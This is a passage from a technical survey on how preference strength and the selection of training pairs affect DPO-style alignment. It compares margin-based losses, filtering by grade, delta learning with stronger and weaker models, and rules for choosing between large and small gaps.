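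A fixed margin forces the model to separate responses that are nearly synonymous, so Mohri and Zhong propose structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), in which the margin grows with the distance between the two responses. This distance can be measured using numerical representations of their meaning or by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. On UltraFeedback and a smaller dataset, SA-DPO outperformed DPO and SimPO, winning 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of response quality.

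Distance isn't the same as preference strength, though. With edit distance, SA-DPO requires almost no margin between two responses that differ only in the unit of a dose, however dangerous one of the doses is. Mohri and Zhong also suggest using the gap between a reward model's scores as the distance, which turns SA-DPO into a form of ODPO.

### Gaps from reward models trained on binary labels

Distilled DPO and MADPO both compute their reward gaps with a reward model trained on binary labels, which in most of the experiments are the same labels that train the policy. If everyone rejects both a response with a dangerous dose and one with a spelling mistake, these gaps can't be used to determine which error is worse. Using them as an offset, a target or a weight doesn't add that information.

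Rho bounds the effect of reward-model errors on MADPO's loss, but the bound again grows exponentially, with a factor of roughly e^(4a), where a is the largest absolute reward. At a = 4, that factor is about 9 million. In Viano and colleagues' analysis, ratings avoid this exponential growth only because they provide separate information about the size of the gap.

Reward models can also be far too confident. People often disagree about which of two Reddit summaries is better. Yet when Rho tested MADPO's stability, enough pairs had a reward margin above 7, which corresponds to a choice probability above 99.9%, to make up 30% of the training data for that test.

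A reward model can still improve training by combining evidence from many similar pairs, which reduces the effect of individual wrong labels and keeps the targets finite. The benefit then comes from cleaner labels rather than new information about strength. Fisch and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Distillation helped when the training data had a misleading length bias, but on Anthropic's helpfulness data, to which they added no bias, distilled DPO and DPO each won 48.2% of the time when compared directly. The version with several reward models won 49.7% to 46.9%.

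### Whether to push strong or weak pairs harder

ODPO treats a large gap as a sign that the pair matters more, whereas MADPO treats it as a sign that the pair is easy and teaches the model little. The table compares the losses when each pair has one correct label and accurate ratings. RIPO and RDPO use equal values of β and β₁, and MADPO uses the settings from the earlier example.

| Loss | Starting push, pair A | Starting push, pair B | Best margin, pair A | Best margin, pair B |
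|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | infinite | infinite |
| ODPO with the full gap, or RDPO | 0.98 | 0.60 | infinite | infinite |
| ODPO with the log of the gap | 0.80 | 0.29 | infinite | infinite |
| Gap as weight | 2.0 | 0.2 | infinite | infinite |
| MADPO | 0.45 | 0.69 | infinite | infinite |
| Soft label | 0.48 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Distilled DPO | 8 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.4 |
| RIPO | 9 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
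| ML-RDPO, V = 1 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 4.02 | 0.73 |

Only the pushes within a row are comparable, because the learning rate can compensate for the overall scale of a loss.

The RLHF objective favours the losses whose best margins equal the gaps, so pair A should end with ten times the margin of pair B. It may still make sense to train longer on weak pairs if they are harder to learn, but that is not a reason to raise their target margin from 0.4 to 1.6.

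Experiments conflict on whether giving weak pairs more weight improves training. In Rho's tests, amplifying weak pairs produced nearly all of MADPO's gain. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests, equal sampling helped the model rank weak pairs correctly, but the model did worse on strong pairs and wrote worse answers than one trained with random sampling, which favours strong pairs. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that equal sampling made the model overfit noisy weak preferences.

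Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. MADPO gives less weight to labels that contradict its reward model, which equal sampling does not do. Its threshold in the stability test was 7, so it would have treated a pair like A, with a gap of 4, as weak and amplified its target. Rho trained on summaries, where even a poor answer is rarely dangerous, and measured success by win rates, which ignore the size of an improvement.

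## Choosing training pairs by strength

A developer can also use preference strength before training, to choose which pairs to train on, and leave the loss binary. The developer might drop near-ties, keep only clear preferences, or generate pairs in which one response is much better than the other. These methods need only a rough estimate of preference strength, because a filter just has to put each pair on the right side of a threshold. Researchers disagree about whether to keep the pairs with strong preferences or those with weak ones.

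### Filtering by grade

For Llama 3, Meta used preference grades to select training pairs but not to weight them. Annotators graded their preferences on a four-step scale like the one for Llama 2. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta used only pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" for DPO and the reward model. It also removed the grade-based margin that Llama 2 had used in the reward model's loss, because the benefit shrank as the dataset grew.

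Such a filter has the same effect as multiplying each pair's loss by 1 or 0. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs like pair A (the dangerous dose), 400 pairs with a gap of 2 in which the rejected answer is wrong but harmless, and 500 pairs like pair B (the clumsy wording). The table gives each group's share of the total push at the start of training.

| Fault in the rejected answer | Gap | Plain DPO | DPO without gaps below 1 | DPO weighted by gap |
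|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | 4 | 10% | 20% | 29% |
| Wrong but harmless | 2 | 40% | 80% | 57% |
| Clumsy wording | 0.4 | 50% | 0% | 14% |

Filtering out the wording pairs doubles the influence of the dangerous-dose pairs. It also removes many wrong labels. If Bradley-Terry judges label each pair once, about 25% of the labels in the full dataset favour the worse answer, compared with 10% after filtering. But a dangerous dose still counts no more than a harmless error, and the model learns nothing about wording.

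Filtering doesn't give the remaining pairs a finite target either. It can make the remaining labels more one-sided, since it removes pairs on which judges often disagree. In the translation experiments with ties, DPO on clear pairs alone produced the best translations but left the model overconfident about near-ties. Filtering also repeats the graders' mistakes. If annotators can't tell which dose is dangerous and mark the safe one only "slightly better", the filter discards the pair.

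### Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

A developer can create large gaps, rather than search for them, by taking the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference between two responses can improve even a model that already writes better responses than either.

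They tested this on Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For 271,000 prompts, its developers had collected responses, many from models with about 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, without using a judge to score them. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original data raised it to 63.0. The 3-billion-parameter model that wrote the chosen responses scored only 57.5.

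Imitating weak responses can make a model worse. In a separate test on UltraFeedback pairs from older, weaker models, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier, in which each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions and is more accurate the closer its direction is to the ideal one. Training towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one moves the student along the difference between their directions. If the teachers' cosine similarities to the ideal are 0.3 and 0.1, that difference has a component of 0.2 towards the ideal, even though both teachers are poor. The teachers' errors also move the student perpendicular to the ideal, but with so many dimensions they rarely reinforce the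 student's own errors, so a limited amount of training usually helps.

To see how large the gap should be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o score a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets made the trained model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. They suspect that DPO was suppressing rejected responses that were much better than the trained model's own.

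Preference labels indicate which way a model should move but not how far, so a model can also overshoot when the gap between two answers is small. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer before DPO training. After training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it used 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. When both answers in the training pairs had three headings, the average barely changed, at 6.1.

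### How Olmo 3 builds its pairs

Ettinger and colleagues applied delta learning to the Olmo 3 models. For the Think models, which reason at length before answering, they used 200,000 prompts, with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. DPO raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter development model from 70.3 to 72.9, while further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered it to 64.5.

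For the Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning, the developers also had a GPT model judge responses from many models. Their first attempt did no better than the older OLMo 2 data, probably because most of the newer models wrote good answers, so the responses differed little in quality. They then deliberately made the rejected responses worse. The table shows the average score of a 7-billion-parameter development model on nine benchmarks.

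| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 dataset | 55.5 |
| Newer models, judged by GPT | 55.4 |
| Same, always including weak models | 56.3 |
| Same, also rejecting the lowest-scored response | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs combined | 60.4 |

Zephyr's developers had picked rejected responses at random, partly to make training harder. The Olmo 3 results support the opposite choice. On AlpacaEval 2 and a set of logic puzzles, scores stopped rising or fell beyond about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so Ettinger and colleagues tuned the dataset size. In the chat data, they also limited the length difference between the two responses to 100 tokens, because larger models tend to write longer answers.

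A large gap in general ability does not imply a large gap in safety. After DPO, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 42.2 to 69.7, but its safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose slightly, so the pairing method may not have caused the drop.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that pairs from many models, ranked by an AI judge, were still typical in October 2026. New open models such as Limite 1B also still use DPO.

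### When style gives the label away

Curci and colleagues dispute that one stronger and one weaker model are enough to generate preference pairs. They started from a preference dataset for a small OLMo 2 model, in which many models had written the responses and an AI judge had ranked them. They replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, then trained six other models on each version. The original data improved all six on average. With the replacement data, three got worse and the other three stayed level or gained much less.

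Other pairs of models gave similar results. For the OLMo 2 model itself, the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1.

Their explanation is that two models differ in habits as well as quality. Suppose the stronger model uses some stylistic feature in a share p_c of its responses and the weaker one in a share p_r. The probability of guessing the label correctly from that feature alone is

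1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2.

If the stronger model uses bullet points 90% of the time and the weaker one 30%, guessing which response was chosen from bullet points alone is right 80% of the time. A larger dataset doesn't weaken this clue, because every pair comes from the same two models. When the pairs come from many models, the same habit appears sometimes in the chosen response and sometimes in the rejected one.

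On school maths problems, a classifier that saw only formatting could separate the chosen and rejected responses perfectly for one pair of models. However, Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so the evidence that these caused the poor results is indirect. Drawing responses from nine models instead of a single pair, still without a judge, improved the average for three of four trained models, but by at most 1.2 points. The results stayed well below those with judged data, so the judge may have mattered more than the variety of models.

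These findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of judged data using a single pair of models. The two studies trained different models on different prompts, so the method may work only in some settings. Combining both kinds of data, as Olmo 3 did, makes training depend less on the tendencies of two models.

### The case for large gaps

The main argument for choosing pairs with large score gaps is that their labels are more reliable. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) tested this with three sets of 5,000 pairs, with score gaps of 1, 2, and 3 or more. Models trained on larger gaps consistently followed instructions better. The amount of data can't explain the result because the sets were the same size.

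Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, also select pairs with large gaps, but combine scores from reward models with the policy's implicit margin so that the choice does not depend on a single noisy source. In repeated rounds of DPO on newly generated responses, the method improved results by about 3% with a quarter of the new data.

A smaller gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses can work better than the largest possible one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), a study of how to build pairs from a model's own samples, generated 200 responses to each prompt. It reports the best results when the rejected response scored two standard deviations below the average, rather than when it was the lowest-scoring response. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than with the usual method.

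Pairing a chosen response that scored two standard deviations above the average with a rejected one that scored one standard deviation above it gave only 34.6%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that rejected response is still better than about 84% of what the model writes. The poor result may therefore come from training the model against good answers as well as from the small gap in scores.

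The exact threshold may matter little. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026) studied an iterative method related to DPO and varied the minimum gap from one to five points. The number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, peaking at a three-point gap. The study had no run without a filter, and stricter thresholds also changed the mix of responses and the number of training updates, so it can't show how much filtering itself helped.

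Some methods select pairs for agreement between judgements instead of a large overall gap. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) keeps the pairs for which judgements of different aspects of a response conflict least. Training on these pairs worked better than training on all the data. Such a filter could catch serious falsehoods that average scores hide.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) requires several evaluators to agree and keeps only about 3.5% of candidate pairs. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on the filtered data gave an MT-Bench score of 7.80, compared with 7.55 for DPO on 10,000 pairs. Before preference training, the model scored 7.85, so on this test the filter only reduced the harm from that training.

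### The case for small gaps

A pair's weight in the DPO loss falls as its margin grows, so easy pairs soon contribute little to training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) therefore selects the pairs with the smallest implicit margins under a model that has already had preference training. It treats these as boundary cases, where the model's implicit rewards do not clearly separate the better response from the worse one.

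Much of the dispute comes from using the word "gap" for two quantities. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that supporters of large gaps usually measure them with a reward model, while supporters of small gaps measure the policy's implicit margin. A pair can be large by one measure and small by the other. They propose selecting pairs with the highest value of

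|rating gap| − |implicit margin|,

which is high when the reward model sees a large difference that the policy has not yet learned. They compared selection rules by training on the top 40% of pairs under each, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their rule gave the best results with both.

The absolute values protect against errors by the reward model. In one of their examples, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the policy preferred the right one by 5.5. Simple subtraction would give this pair a score of 11.7, and training would concentrate on it. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. But the absolute values also lower the score when the policy is wrong. If the policy strongly favours the dangerous dose in pair A, that pair gets a low score even though it most needs correcting.

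### Hard pairs and wrong labels

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that training on the hardest pairs made models perform worse. To measure difficulty, they trained models with DPO on half of a dataset and calculated the loss on each pair in the other half. Different models learned pairs in much the same order, so difficulty was partly a property of the pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the pairs with the lowest loss. Using the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, it raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16% over DPO.

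Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs exceed a model's capacity. In tests with Qwen 2.5, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, which they take as evidence that wrong labels weren't the main problem. But this test can't rule out near-ties, because if 40% of the labels on such pairs are wrong, reversing them all makes 60% wrong.

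DOTA takes almost the opposite approach, selecting the pairs likely to produce the largest gradients. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), argue that a large score gap is of little use if the model has already learned the preference. DOTA estimates gradient size from the current model's probabilities alone, and picks promising questions without first generating responses to all of them. In tests on 13 tasks, using three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut total computation to about a third without lowering performance.

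The next table shows how the rules treat four cases. The implicit margin is 0 for pairs the policy has not learned, 4 for a pair it has learned, and −4 for a pair whose label contradicts what it has learned. The last row uses a pair's weight in the DPO loss as a stand-in for the size of its gradient.

| Rule | Dangerous dose, not learned | Dangerous dose, learned | Dangerous dose, label reversed | Clumsy wording, not learned |
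|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rating gap | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Smallest implicit margin, ignoring its sign | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Highest difference between the two | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Lowest loss | 0.69 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.69 |
| Highest weight | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Only Huang and colleagues' rule clearly favours the pair about the dangerous dose, which the policy has yet to learn. The lowest-loss rule discards the pair with the reversed label but favours pairs the policy has already learned. The highest-weight rule picks that mislabelled pair first. DOTA may be safer than this suggests, because it is online and gets its labels from a reward model rather than an old dataset. Selective DPO's more cautious rule makes more sense for a fixed dataset with many wrong labels.

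### When the chosen response is worse than the model's own

Filtered DPO selects pairs by the quality of the chosen response rather than by the gap between the two responses. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) have the policy generate a response to each prompt at the start of every epoch. They drop the pair if a reward model scores this response above the chosen one. They reason that making a poor response more likely takes probability away from better ones.

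They tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. A quarter of the responses came from the original dataset and the rest from the fine-tuned starting model. With GPT-4o as judge, filtering raised the win rate against the starting model from 54.3% to 62.8% on helpfulness and from 89.1% to 94.4% on harmlessness. Requiring the policy's response to win by a margin before dropping a pair gave no benefit.

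This rule seems to conflict with delta learning, since it would probably discard many of the weak pairs that improved Tülu 3. But the quality of the chosen responses also affected that improvement. When the chosen responses came from a model that scored 11 points below the starting model on average, DPO raised the starting model's average score by only 2.1 points. Chosen responses about as good as the starting model's own were enough for most of the gain.

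Filtered DPO can also remove useful examples of what the model should avoid. If the policy writes a clearer safe answer than the chosen one in pair A, the filter drops the whole pair, including the dangerous answer. Morimura and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not consider the rejected response.

### How far well-chosen binary pairs can go

The best evidence that binary labels can suffice comes from the experiments on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Better-chosen pairs raised the Olmo 3 development model's average score by 4.9 points over the older preference data, with a binary loss in both cases. For Tülu 3, pairs could be labelled without a judge, by ranking responses by the size of the model that produced them. GPT-4o agreed with this ranking on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave a slightly lower average score than training on the size-based labels (62.9 versus 63.4).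 Increasing the average gap between paired responses also stopped helping beyond about half a point.

Both experiments measured average performance on benchmarks, most of which test whether answers are correct, and gave no extra weight to the most harmful mistakes. The levelling-off concerns the average gap in a dataset, so it doesn't show that every pair should count equally. In Whitfill and Slocum's artificial experiment, cardinal DPO gained much more reward than DPO when trained on the same pairs, but it also used a different form of loss.

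A more direct test would be to train one model with a binary loss and another with a strength-aware loss on the same filtered pairs. Morimura and colleagues suggest combining their filter with methods such as ODPO, but leave this to future work.
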